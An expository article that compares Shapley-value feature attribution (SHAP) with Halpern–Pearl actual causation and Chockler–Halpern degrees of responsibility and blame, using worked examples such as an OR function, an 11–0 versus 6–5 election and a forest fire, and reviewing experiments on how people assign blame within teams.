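# Actual causation and degree of responsibility as alternatives to Shapley attribution

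## Two ways to score the features behind an output

Feature attribution is the part of explainable artificial intelligence that explains single outputs of a model, such as the rejection of one loan application or the label given to one photograph. An attribution method gives each feature of the input a number that represents its role in producing that output. The input is called the instance and has one value for each feature, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. The model is a function $f$, and its output for the instance is $f(x)$.

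Cooperative game theory and the theory of actual causation each provide a way to score the features behind an output. In cooperative game theory, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this rule to models, treating features as the members, and called the method SHAP. In the theory of actual causation, Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines what it takes for one particular event to have caused another. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns that yes-or-no verdict into a score, the degree of responsibility.

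Both theories address a problem with varying one feature at a time and observing the output. Two early general-purpose attribution methods did this, measuring a feature's contribution as the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction when only that feature varied. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the problem with the expression 1 OR 1. Masking either 1 leaves the result certain to be 1, because the other 1 is enough. Both values therefore come out as irrelevant, which leaves nothing to account for the result.

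This is called overdetermination, where two or more factors are each enough to bring about the outcome, so removing one changes nothing. The legal but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A, also fails in such cases. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives the medical example of a road accident that leaves the victim with a catastrophic head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would be fatal. The victim would still have died if either injury had been absent, so neither passes the test.

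Shapley's rule scores a feature by averaging what it adds to every possible set of other features. Under actual causation, a feature counts as a cause if there is just one hypothetical setting of the other features in which the outcome depends on it. Its degree of responsibility then reflects how many changes separate that setting from what actually happened.

### Shapley values and SHAP

A coalitional game consists of a set $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ of players and a function $v$ that assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every coalition $S\subseteq N$, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

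$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players join one by one in random order. With three players, $i$ comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third, $i$ comes second, and each of the other two players comes first equally often, so each one-member coalition gets a weight of 1/6.

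Shapley derived the formula from requirements for a fair division. Štrumbelj and Kononenko list four, and no other rule satisfies all of them. Efficiency requires the values to sum to $v(N)$. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every coalition to receive the same value. The dummy axiom requires a player who adds nothing to any coalition to receive 0. Additivity requires a player's value in the sum of two games to equal the sum of the player's values in each.

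Štrumbelj and Kononenko also derive the same scores in a second way, which makes it easier to see how redundant features are treated. They break the worth of a coalition into interactions, one for each subset of its members, and split each interaction equally among the features in it. Two redundant features have a negative interaction, because together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone, and half of that negative amount goes to each feature's score.

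None of this applies to a model until someone decides what a coalition of features is worth. The rule that fixes this is the value function. Lundberg and Lee take the expected output of the model given the features in the coalition:

$$v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]-E[f(z)].$$

Here $z$ is a random input, and $z_S=x_S$ means that the features in $S$ have the values they have in the instance. The second term, the expected output when no feature is fixed, makes the empty coalition worth 0. Efficiency then takes the form

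$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=f(x)-E[f(z)],$$

so that the scores sum to the output minus its reference value. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They consider all methods that write the output as a base value plus one term per feature, and prove that only the Shapley values combine local accuracy with two further properties. Missingness gives a score of 0 to any feature absent from the input. Consistency concerns a change of model: if a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall.

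For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ with weight $w_j$ simplifies to $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, so a feature at its average value scores zero, however large its weight. Most models don't simplify this way, and the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so practical implementations estimate the values by sampling or exploit the structure of the model.

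The expectation in the value function requires a background distribution, which supplies the values of the features outside the coalition and may be a single reference input. The uniqueness theorem does not determine this choice, because its axioms only constrain how to divide $v(N)$ among the features once $v$ has been chosen.

One option is a single reference input $x'$. Features in the coalition keep their values from $x$, the others take theirs from $x'$, and the reference value is $f(x')$. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead average over all possible inputs with equal weight, which is a uniform background. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the conditional distribution of the missing features given those in the coalition. This is hard to compute, so they approximate it with the marginal distribution, which treats the missing features as independent of those in the coalition.

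Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation, which uses marginal expectations, is right and the definition, which uses conditional expectations, is wrong. Suppose $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, with two binary features that always agree, so that (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/2. At the instance (1,1) the output exceeds its mean by 1/2. Marginal expectations assign all of this to $x_1$. Under conditional expectations, however, learning that $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$ too, so the coalition {2} has the same value as {1}, and each feature scores 1/4 although the model does not use $x_2$. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to the value function $v$, which depends on $x_2$ even though $f$ does not. Janzing and colleagues regard the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output, so for them the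 relevant quantity is what the output would be if someone set an input by hand, and setting $x_2$ by hand gives no information about $x_1$.

The argument holds if the aim is to explain the function. But the marginal rule evaluates $f$ at (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur under this distribution, and a model trained on strongly correlated data may behave oddly at such points.

The background matters even when the features are independent. Let $f=x_1+x_2$, where each feature is 1 or 2, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and the second equal 2. At (2,2) the scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ whenever $p$ and $q$ do. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi, who devised the example, considered this a violation of symmetry because the function treats its two arguments alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value farther from its mean does contribute more to the output's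 deviation from the mean. Their reply is fair if that deviation is what needs explaining, but a refused applicant may well want something else explained.

### Causal models, contexts and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and a set of structural equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and the equations determine the values of the endogenous ones. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses a forest fire as its running example. Let $L=1$ if lightning strikes, $MD=1$ if an arsonist drops a lit match, and $FF=1$ if the forest burns. If either source of fire suffices, the equation is $FF=\max(L,MD)$. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is $FF=\min(L,MD)$. An exogenous variable $U$ represents the weather, the arsonist's state of mind and whatever else determines whether lightning strikes and the arsonist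 drops the match.

A context $\vec u$ is a setting of the exogenous variables. The theory mostly deals with models without feedback, in which the context determines every other value and the equations can be solved in order. An intervention that sets $X$ to $x$ produces the model $M_{X\leftarrow x}$, which replaces the equation for $X$ with $X=x$ and keeps all the other equations. The equals sign therefore works like an assignment in a programming language. Setting $MD$ to 0 can prevent the fire, but setting $FF$ to 1 by other means, such as a volcanic eruption, does not change $MD$. The notation $(M,\vec u)\models[Y\leftarrow y]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in model $M$ and context $\vec u$ after an intervention that sets $Y$ to $y$.

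Halpern and Pearl define causation using models that already contain causal relations. They argue that this isn't circular, because the equations encode general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, while the definition concerns whether the lightning started this particular fire. They also accept that C may be a cause of E in one model but not in a slightly different one. They consider this an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model better represents the situation. A sound verdict therefore depends on a good choice of variables.

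### The Halpern–Pearl definition and its two revisions

Let $\varphi$ be the outcome, for example $FF=1$, and let $\vec X=\vec x$ be a set of variables with their actual values. Under Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition, $\vec X=\vec x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ in $(M,\vec u)$ when the following conditions hold.

- AC1: the candidate cause and the outcome both happened, $(M,\vec u)\models(\vec X=\vec x)\wedge\varphi$.
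- AC2(a): the endogenous variables divide into two groups, $\vec Z$, which includes $\vec X$, and $\vec W$, and some pair of settings, $\vec w$ for the second group and $\vec x'$ for the candidate cause, undoes the outcome: $(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\vec X\leftarrow\vec x']\neg\varphi$.
- AC2(b): with $\vec X$ at its actual value the outcome survives the setting $\vec w$, even if any of the variables in $\vec Z$ go back to their actual values $\vec z^*$. In symbols, $(M,\vec u)\models[\vec Z'\leftarrow\vec z^*,\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\vec X\leftarrow\vec x]\varphi$, whichever subset $\vec Z'$ of $\vec Z$ one picks.
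- AC3: $\vec X$ is minimal, so that no smaller part of it satisfies the other conditions.

AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that it can be applied under a contingency, a hypothetical setting $\vec w$ of other variables. When lightning and a dropped match each suffice to start a fire, the fire does not actually depend on the lightning, but it does under the contingency $MD=0$, where no match is dropped. AC2(b) requires that the contingency not remove the outcome by itself. It also rules out factors that were pre-empted, meaning that another factor brought about the outcome and thereby stopped them from doing so. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

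A counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl led to the updated definition of 2005. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, work through it. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so $D=(A\wedge B)\vee C$. In fact A loads, B does not shoot, and C does. Loading a gun that nobody fired should not count as a cause of the death. Yet under the contingency in which B shoots and C does not, the death depends on A's loading, and the original AC2(b) has no objection. The updated version requires the outcome to survive every part of the contingency as well as the whole:

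$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec Z'\leftarrow\vec z^*,\vec W'\leftarrow\vec w,\vec X\leftarrow\vec x]\varphi\quad\text{for all }\vec W'\subseteq\vec W\text{ and }\vec Z'\subseteq\vec Z.$$

In the part where C holds his fire and B does as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so the condition fails and A's loading no longer counts as a cause. As a side effect of the revision, a cause may need several variables, whereas under the original definition it is always a single variable with its value. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues note that a single variable is still enough in all the standard examples.

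Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the other half of AC2. In his modified definition a contingency may only freeze variables at the values they actually had:

$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\vec X\leftarrow\vec x']\neg\varphi,\quad\text{where }(M,\vec u)\models\vec W=\vec w.$$

AC2(b) is then unnecessary. If $\vec X$ and $\vec W$ both have their actual values, nothing differs from what happened, and AC1 already guarantees the outcome.

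When lightning and the match are each sufficient for the fire, the modified definition rules out the contingency $MD=0$ because the match did drop, so neither factor alone is a cause. The two together form one cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. When the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself. The modified definition therefore distinguishes two cases that the older versions treat alike. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. The converse is false, as the loaded gun example shows for the original version.

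Halpern does not claim that his definition is the right one, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is. An example he takes from the philosophical literature shows how much the equations leave out. An assassin has a change of heart and does not poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Survival requires either the antidote or the absence of poison, and both are present, so the equation has the same form as the one for the fire that either source could start alone. The original and updated definitions therefore count the antidote as a cause of survival, which most people would deny. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, along with the assassin's restraint. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock propose ranking situations by how normal they are and considering only contingencies at least as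 normal as what happened. To apply this to a classifier, someone would have to supply the ranking.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of $X=x$ for $\varphi$ as

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of variables that must change from their actual values to produce a contingency that satisfies AC2. If $X=x$ is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. A but-for cause needs no contingency, so $k=0$ and the score is 1. If the outcome depends on the cause only after other variables have changed, the score lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is never negative, whereas a Shapley value is negative when the feature lowers the output on average over the orders in which the features can join.

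The definition of degree of responsibility uses no probabilities, because it takes the context and the equations as given. A related measure, the degree of blame, is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that an agent considered possible before acting. Chockler and Halpern illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. SHAP instead averages over coalitions of features and over values that the instance does not have.

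Later papers that adopt the modified definition write responsibility differently. Yaacov and colleagues put it at

$$\frac{1}{|\vec X|+|\vec W|},$$

where $\vec X$ is an actual cause that contains the variable, $\vec W$ is the set of variables frozen in the contingency, and the pair makes the sum as small as possible. This formula counts variables held fixed as well as variables changed, and the two formulas can give different numbers for the same model.

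The two formulas give different scores in Halpern's variant of the forest fire. The model has three further variables for how the fire started: $F_L$ for lightning alone, $F_M$ for the match alone and $F_{LM}$ for both. There is a fire if any of them is 1. Lightning strikes and the match drops, so only $F_{LM}$ is 1. Without the lightning, $F_M$ would become 1 and the forest would still burn. But if $F_M$ is frozen at its actual value of 0, the fire depends on the lightning. This contingency changes no variable from its actual value, so $k=0$ and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the lightning a responsibility of 1. The later formula counts the frozen variable and gives 1/2. The same discrepancy arises in cases of pre-emption, so comparing responsibility scores from different papers requires checking which formula each paper uses.

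### A classifier as a causal model of depth two

Applying these ideas to a black-box classifier requires a causal model of it. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, use the simplest one available. The endogenous variables are the features and the output $y$. Some unknown process outside the model sets the features, no feature has a causal effect on another, and the only equation that matters is $y=f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. The model therefore has two layers (depth two), and the context only supplies the instance. The output must be binary, but this is a minor restriction, because we can explain why an image model answered "cat" by using a function that is 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else.

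Assuming that the features are independent is more restrictive. Biradar and colleagues concede that this loses some generality but defend it on practical grounds, because the causal relations between real features are usually unknown. Any correlation between features must then come from the outside process. Janzing and colleagues give a better defence by distinguishing a person's true attributes from the numbers entered into the program. Anyone can enter a higher income and leave the savings unchanged, so the assumption holds exactly for the program. It fails only when the question is what would happen if the person's income rose.

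For some data, even the question about the program requires a model of how the inputs depend on each other. Yaacov and colleagues study classifiers that predict how a business process will end from the sequence of events so far. Changing one event may change those that follow, so they let each event depend on all earlier ones and consider only sequences that the process could produce. Causal explanations here raise the same worry as marginal expectations in SHAP, that an explanation may rest on inputs that never occur.

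A set of features is a minimal change set if changing their values can alter the output but changing only some of them cannot. When no input depends on another, freezing an input at its actual value has no effect, so the contingencies in the modified definition of an actual cause make no difference and its causes are exactly the minimal change sets. Then $|\vec W|=0$, and a feature's responsibility is 1 over the size of the smallest minimal change set that contains it, or 0 if no such set does. Biradar and colleagues, who call these sets but-for causes, define their responsibility index by the same rule.

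For binary features, the updated definition gives the same number. Suppose that feature $i$ belongs to a minimal change set $S$, and let the contingency flip the other members of $S$. The output now depends on $i$. Since no smaller part of $S$ can alter the output, the output stays the same under every part of the contingency as long as $i$ keeps its value, as the updated AC2(b) requires. So $|S|-1$ changes are enough. Conversely, if $i$ is a cause under some contingency, flipping the contingency's changed features together with $i$ alters the output, but flipping any subset of them without $i$ does not. The flipped features therefore include a minimal change set that contains $i$. If $S$ is now the smallest such set, the smallest contingency changes $k = |S|-1$ features, so $1/(k+1) = 1/|S|$.

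This equality fails under the original definition, even for binary features. A's loading of the unfired gun belongs to no minimal change set, because C's shot alone determines the outcome. Yet that definition assigns the loading a responsibility of 1/3, based on a contingency with two changes.

The restriction to binary features is also necessary. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, that lights when at least two switches agree. The actual positions are 1, −1 and −1. Moving either the second or the third switch to 0 turns the lamp off, so each is a minimal change set on its own, and the first switch belongs to none. The updated definition still makes the first switch a cause. Its contingency moves the second switch to 1, where it agrees with the first and the lamp stays lit. Moving the first switch to 0 then turns the lamp off. Because the contingency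 needs only one change, the first switch gets a responsibility of 1/2, compared with 0 under the modified definition. This cannot happen with binary features, because each has only one alternative value.

### The scores for $x_1$ OR $x_2$

Consider $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\vee x_2$ at the instance (1,1). Changing one feature at a time fails here because neither change alone alters the output. Changing both does, so {1,2} is the only minimal change set and each feature has responsibility 1/2. All three versions of the definition of actual causation give this value. In the original and updated versions, each feature is a cause with one change in its contingency, and in the modified version, each is part of a joint cause of size two.

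The Shapley values depend on the worth of the four coalitions, here for two backgrounds.

| Coalition | Worth against the reference (0,0) | Worth against a uniform background |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1/4 |

Against the baseline (0,0), whichever feature joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each has Shapley value 1/2, and the two values sum to the full difference of 1. With a uniform background, the expected output is 3/4 before any feature is fixed, because three of the four inputs yield 1. Fixing either feature raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko obtain 1/8 for each feature. In their other derivation, each feature alone contributes 1/4, and the interaction of −1/4 is split equally between them, which again gives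 1/8 each.

The agreement at 1/2 thus depends on the reference. Against (0,1), which also yields 1, both features have a Shapley value of 0 because there is no difference in output to divide. The two scores can differ by a larger factor when there are more features. For an OR of ten features, all equal to 1, each feature has responsibility 1/10. Its Shapley value is also 1/10 against a reference of all zeros, but 1/10,240 with a uniform background, because nearly every input already yields 1.

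The comparison also depends on the function. Suppose AND replaces OR, as in a forest fire that needs both lightning and a match, and the instance is still (1,1). Changing either feature alters the output, so each has responsibility 1. The Shapley values against (0,0) are still 1/2 each, because the feature added last gets the credit and each feature is last in half of the orderings. By efficiency, the Shapley values sum to the difference in output between (1,1) and (0,0), which is 1 for both functions. Responsibilities have no fixed total, and they sum to 1 for OR and 2 for AND.

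## An election won 11–0 or 6–5, and how people assign responsibility in teams

A majority vote lies between OR, where one yes is enough, and AND, where every input must be yes. Chockler and Halpern use such a vote to introduce the degree of responsibility. Eleven people choose between Mr. B and Mr. G, and Mr. B wins if he gets at least six votes. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so no vote is a cause under the but-for test. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have changed the result by voting for Mr. G instead.

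### One election scored both ways

At 11–0, a voter becomes decisive once five of the others have switched to Mr. G. The smallest contingency therefore has $k=5$ changes, and each voter has responsibility 1/6. At 6–5, each of Mr. B's six voters is already decisive and has responsibility 1. The five people who voted for Mr. G did not cause his opponent's victory and have responsibility 0. In general, if $w$ people vote for the winner and the rule requires $q$ votes, each winning voter has responsibility $1/(w-q+1)$. With 1001 voters, a majority is 501, so each voter in a 1001–0 win has responsibility 1/501.

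The Shapley calculation starts from a reference election in which everyone votes against Mr. B. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least six votes for him and 0 otherwise. At 11–0, the sixth voter to join secures his win. Each voter is sixth in one eleventh of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11. At 6–5, Mr. B wins only once all six of his voters have joined. Each of the six is equally often the last of them to join, so each gets 1/6. His opponents vote as they do in the reference election, so they add nothing and get 0.

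| Result | Responsibility of each winning voter | Sum of responsibilities | Shapley value of each winning voter | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 | 1 |
| 9–2 | 1/4 | 9/4 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 7/2 | 1/7 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |

From the top row to the bottom row, responsibility rises sixfold but the Shapley value less than doubles. This is because responsibility depends on how many votes the winner had to spare, while the Shapley value against this reference depends only on how many people voted for him. If all eleven vote yes, the Shapley value is 1/11 whatever the quota, but responsibility is 1/11 when one vote is enough, 1/6 under majority rule and 1 when the vote must be unanimous.

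The result changes if voters outside the coalition are instead assumed to toss a fair coin. At 11–0, each voter then has a Shapley value of 1/22, or about 0.045. At 6–5, each winning voter has about 0.185 and each losing voter about −0.122. The values sum to 1/2 in both elections because Mr. B had an even chance before anyone's vote was known. Each winning voter's value is about four times as large at 6–5 as at 11–0, because the winners' values must offset the losers' negative ones. Shapley values can therefore reflect how close a vote was, although they still have to sum to a fixed total.

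### Being decisive and sharing the credit

Someone who asks what made Mr. B win probably wants to know which votes the result hinged on, and responsibility is the better guide to that. At 6–5 the victory needed all six votes, and each was no less necessary because the other five were necessary too. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) cite Michael Zimmerman's similar view in moral philosophy that several people can each be fully responsible for what their group did, in the sense that sharing responsibility does not reduce it. They add that a murderer's sentence is no shorter merely because others took part.

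Responsibility can also be read as a safety margin. Chockler and Halpern apply it to program verification, which checks whether a system meets a formal specification. If the specification requires some condition to hold at least once, and it holds in three states of the system, each state has responsibility 1/3, and the specification would still be met if the condition failed in any two of them. A Shapley value of 1/3 would not show this margin, because each state would score 1/3 whether the specification needed only one of the three or all of them, measured against a reference in which the condition never holds.

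Sharing credit is a different task, and here the case for the Shapley value is strong. If Mr. B used responsibilities to divide a fixed reward among his supporters after a 6–5 win, he would owe the entire reward to each of six people. The sum of the responsibilities also has no obvious meaning, since it falls from 6 to 11/6 as his support grows from six votes to eleven. Dividing each responsibility by the sum gives 1/6 for the 6–5 win and 1/11 for the 11–0 win. These are the Shapley values when the reference is everyone voting against him, because the winning voters are interchangeable. But the division removes the information about how many votes he had to spare, which was the reason for using responsibility.

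The same holds for models with numerical outputs. If a model values a house at 40,000 dollars above the average, a user may want to know how much of that comes from location and how much from floor area. The efficiency property of Shapley values guarantees that these amounts add up to the total. Responsibility can measure how close a feature came to being decisive for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the valuation exceeds some threshold, but it does not divide the 40,000 dollars among the features.

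### Blame as expected responsibility

Responsibility takes the votes as known. The degree of blame applies to someone who had to act before knowing them. Let $\mathcal K$ be the set of situations that the agent considers possible, each consisting of a causal model $M$ and a context $\vec u$, and let $\Pr$ be the agent's probabilities over them. The degree of blame for setting $X$ to $x$ is

$$\sum_{(M,\vec u)\in\mathcal K}\Pr(M,\vec u)\; dr\bigl((M_{X\leftarrow x},\vec u),X=x,\varphi\bigr),$$

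where $dr$ is the degree of responsibility for the outcome $\varphi$. In the firing squad, each marksman's blame of 1/10 is the probability he gives to having the only live bullet. If he wrongly feels certain that someone else has the bullet, his blame is 0 even though his shot kills the prisoner and his responsibility is 1.

The vote works the same way. Suppose a supporter of Mr. B expects each of the other ten voters to toss a fair coin. Her degree of blame for his victory is then about 0.40, the average of her responsibility over all the possible counts, with 0 for those where he loses. Once the votes are in, her responsibility may be 1, 1/6 or any value in the table between them.

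The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities enter the formula. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies because a drug has side effects in people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the side effects, the degree of blame relative to the doctor's actual beliefs is 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about them and checked the patient's blood pressure, and relative to the beliefs the doctor should have had, the degree of blame is high. The choice of beliefs plays much the same role as the choice of background distribution in SHAP, and the mathematics doesn't determine either choice.

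Blame and Shapley values can also be combined. According to *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Schölkopf and Jin, 2024), Friedenberg and Halpern measure how blameworthy a group is and then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among its members. This fits the division of labour above, since the group's blame is a fixed quantity to be shared. Schölkopf and Jin object that members who contribute more to a joint task may get more of the blame, contrary to intuition. Chockler and Halpern also rely on intuition when they give a voter less responsibility for an 11–0 win than for a 6–5 win, so it matters how people actually judge such cases.

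### Teams of interchangeable players

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) tested the formula $1/(k+1)$ on 69 people. Each participant played ten rounds of a computer game in a team with three simulated players. In each round the participant had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The team won or lost depending on the four players' errors, and the participant then rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. Three groups of participants played under different rules. In one group, the team won if the errors summed to no more than six. In another, it won if nobody was off by more than two, and in the third, if at least one player had the exact answer.

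Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three models, none of which had adjustable parameters. The matching model scores players by the size of their errors. The counterfactual model gives 10 to players who pass the but-for test and 0 to everyone else. The structural model multiplies Chockler and Halpern's responsibility by 10. Suppose the team wins only if nobody is off by more than two, and the errors are 4, 1, 2 and 3. Two players have failed, so neither could have changed the result alone. The counterfactual model therefore gives everyone 0, while the structural model gives 5 to each player who failed.

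The structural model had a median correlation of 0.61 with individual participants' ratings, compared with 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.42 for the matching model. It was the best of the three for 52 participants, and the matching model was best for the other 17. This is good evidence that people hold players responsible even when the result did not depend on any one of them. But participants also gave more blame for larger errors even when the size of the error did not affect the result, which $1/(k+1)$ does not predict.

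Part of that discrepancy may come from what counts as one change. If one player is off by three and another by five, correcting the second player is one change if the unit is a player, but three changes if the unit is a point of error. Numerical features have the same ambiguity, since the standard formula counts a change in income as one change whether it is $1 or $50,000.

The game also can't distinguish responsibility from an equal division of blame when several players each did enough to lose the round, because both give the same result. In the example, both assign 5 to each of the two players. An experiment needs players with different roles to tell the two explanations apart.

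### Teams with different roles

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) designed such teams in *Finding fault*. In their first experiment, 83 education students read about four chefs on a television show. Chefs A and B each make a starter, C makes the main course and D makes the dessert. The team wins if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter succeed. A and B are therefore substitutes, while A and C are complements.

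When all four chefs fail, A becomes decisive after two changes, to C and D, and has a score of 1/3. If C succeeds, only D has to change, and A's score rises to 1/2. If B succeeds instead, A becomes decisive only if B's success is also undone, so Zultan and colleagues count three changes and give A a score of 1/4. Equal division gives A 1/3 whether B or C succeeds, because three chefs share the blame in both cases.

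On a seven-point scale, the students gave A a mean blame rating of 4.46 when B succeeded and 5.43 when C did. Equal division cannot explain this difference. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 61 psychology students judged players of a clicking game with the same team structure. On a scale from 0 to 10, A's blame was 3.69 when B succeeded and 6.00 when C succeeded. It rose to 6.95 when both C and D succeeded, which made A decisive.

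Two results conflicted with $1/(k+1)$. First, participants did not blame A significantly more when C succeeded than when everyone failed. A's blame was 5.43 when C succeeded and 5.55 when everyone failed in the first experiment, and 6.00 and 5.75 in the second. Second, when everyone failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although all four need two changes to become decisive. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people also consider how many ways a player could become decisive. A has only one way, which requires both C and D to succeed, while C has two, because D must succeed along with either A or B.

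Their extended model combines the paths into one equivalent number of changes. If the paths have lengths $n_1,\dots,n_m$, then

$$k=\frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}1/n_j},$$

and responsibility is still $1/(k+1)$. For C, two paths of length two give $k=1$ and a score of 1/2, while A stays at 1/3. The standard formula ignores such differences, which is also an objection to using it for features.

The ratings differ more from the versions of responsibility used for classifiers. When B succeeds, A belongs to no minimal change set, because turning C and D into successes wins the contest whatever A does. Only the original Halpern–Pearl definition allows the score of 1/4, and the updated and modified definitions both give A a responsibility of 0. Participants still gave A substantial blame, which the later definitions do not reproduce, although participants may have been blaming A for a bad dish rather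 than for the team's defeat.

### What Shapley values would have predicted

None of the three papers on team games fits a Shapley value to its ratings. The closest model in them is equal division, which Zultan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Its shares add up to a fixed total of 1, as Shapley values do, but unlike Shapley values it ignores the structure of the team. Its failure to fit the ratings is therefore not evidence against Shapley values.

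To calculate Shapley values, let the reference be a team in which everyone succeeds, and let a coalition be worth 1 if the team loses when only that coalition's members perform as they actually did. When all four chefs fail, C and D have Shapley values of 5/12 each, and A and B have 1/12 each. This agrees with the extra blame participants gave C and D.

In the third experiment, forty people in the United States judged a team that wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or both A and B do. The table compares the mean blame they assigned to each member when everyone fails, on a scale from 0 to 20, with each model's scores.

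| Player | Mean blame | Responsibility | Multiple-paths model | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| B | 13.35 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| C | 15.35 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| D | 19.25 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 7/12 |

Participants blamed D more than C, as the other two models predict but the standard formula does not. Zultan and colleagues were surprised that C's mean blame fell from 15.35 to 11.87 when B succeeded, because this contradicted every model they had considered. C's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2, since C needs one change to become decisive in either case. The Shapley value falls from 1/4 to 1/6. When everyone fails, adding C's failure turns a win into a loss in every coalition that contains A or B but not D. When B succeeds, adding C's failure has this effect only in the coalition containing only A.

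The Shapley value is less accurate about the sizes of the differences. It gives D seven times A's score, but participants' ratings for D were only about one and a half times as high as those for A. It also predicts that A's blame doubles from 1/12 to 1/6 when B succeeds, but the ratings hardly changed. Degree of responsibility also overpredicts this change, rising from 1/3 to 1/2. These calculations were done after the fact on a handful of averages, so they justify a proper test of a Shapley model but can't replace it.

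### Judgments about who was critical beforehand

Comparing wins and losses causes problems for both scores. When two players both succeed, they have the same responsibilities as the features in AND and OR, which are 1 each if the team needed both to succeed and 1/2 each if it needed only one. When both players fail, these values are reversed. Each player has responsibility 1/2 if the team needed both to succeed, because correcting one failure would not have been enough, and 1 if one success would have been enough.

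Lagnado and colleagues found that people follow the formula for wins but reverse it for losses. People gave a failed player more responsibility when the team had needed everyone, even when four players had failed and that player was three changes away from being decisive. Shapley values do not explain this either. Against a reference in which everyone succeeds, two failed players get 1/2 each, whether the team needs both of them or only one. If each player instead has a probability $p$ of succeeding in the background, the size of a failed player's score is $p^2/2$ when the team needs both players and $p(2-p)/2$ when it needs only one, so the score is never larger when the team needs both.

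Lagnado and colleagues propose that people also judge how critical a player was before anyone had played. Their simplest measure gives 1 to a player whose success the team needs, and divides 1 equally among players who can stand in for one another. To test it, they asked 40 participants recruited online to rate how critical a player was in various teams, and then to rate the player's responsibility in nine sets of four results. The measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the criticality ratings.

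The responsibility ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with $1/(k+1)$ alone and 0.67 with the criticality measure alone. A weighted combination of the two reached 0.90, a clear improvement, although its weight and intercept were fitted to the data. The result is less informative about whether responsibility needs to come in degrees, because combining criticality with a plain but-for test gave 0.89, and the but-for test and $1/(k+1)$ were almost perfectly correlated across these situations.

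The better evidence for degrees of responsibility comes from results that held criticality constant. Mean responsibility ratings were 48 for a player two changes away from being decisive, 58 for a player one change away, and 82 and 90 in two cases where the player was decisive. A but-for test would give the first two players 0. The ratings rise in the order that Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts, though less steeply than the formula's values, which rise from 1/3 to 1.

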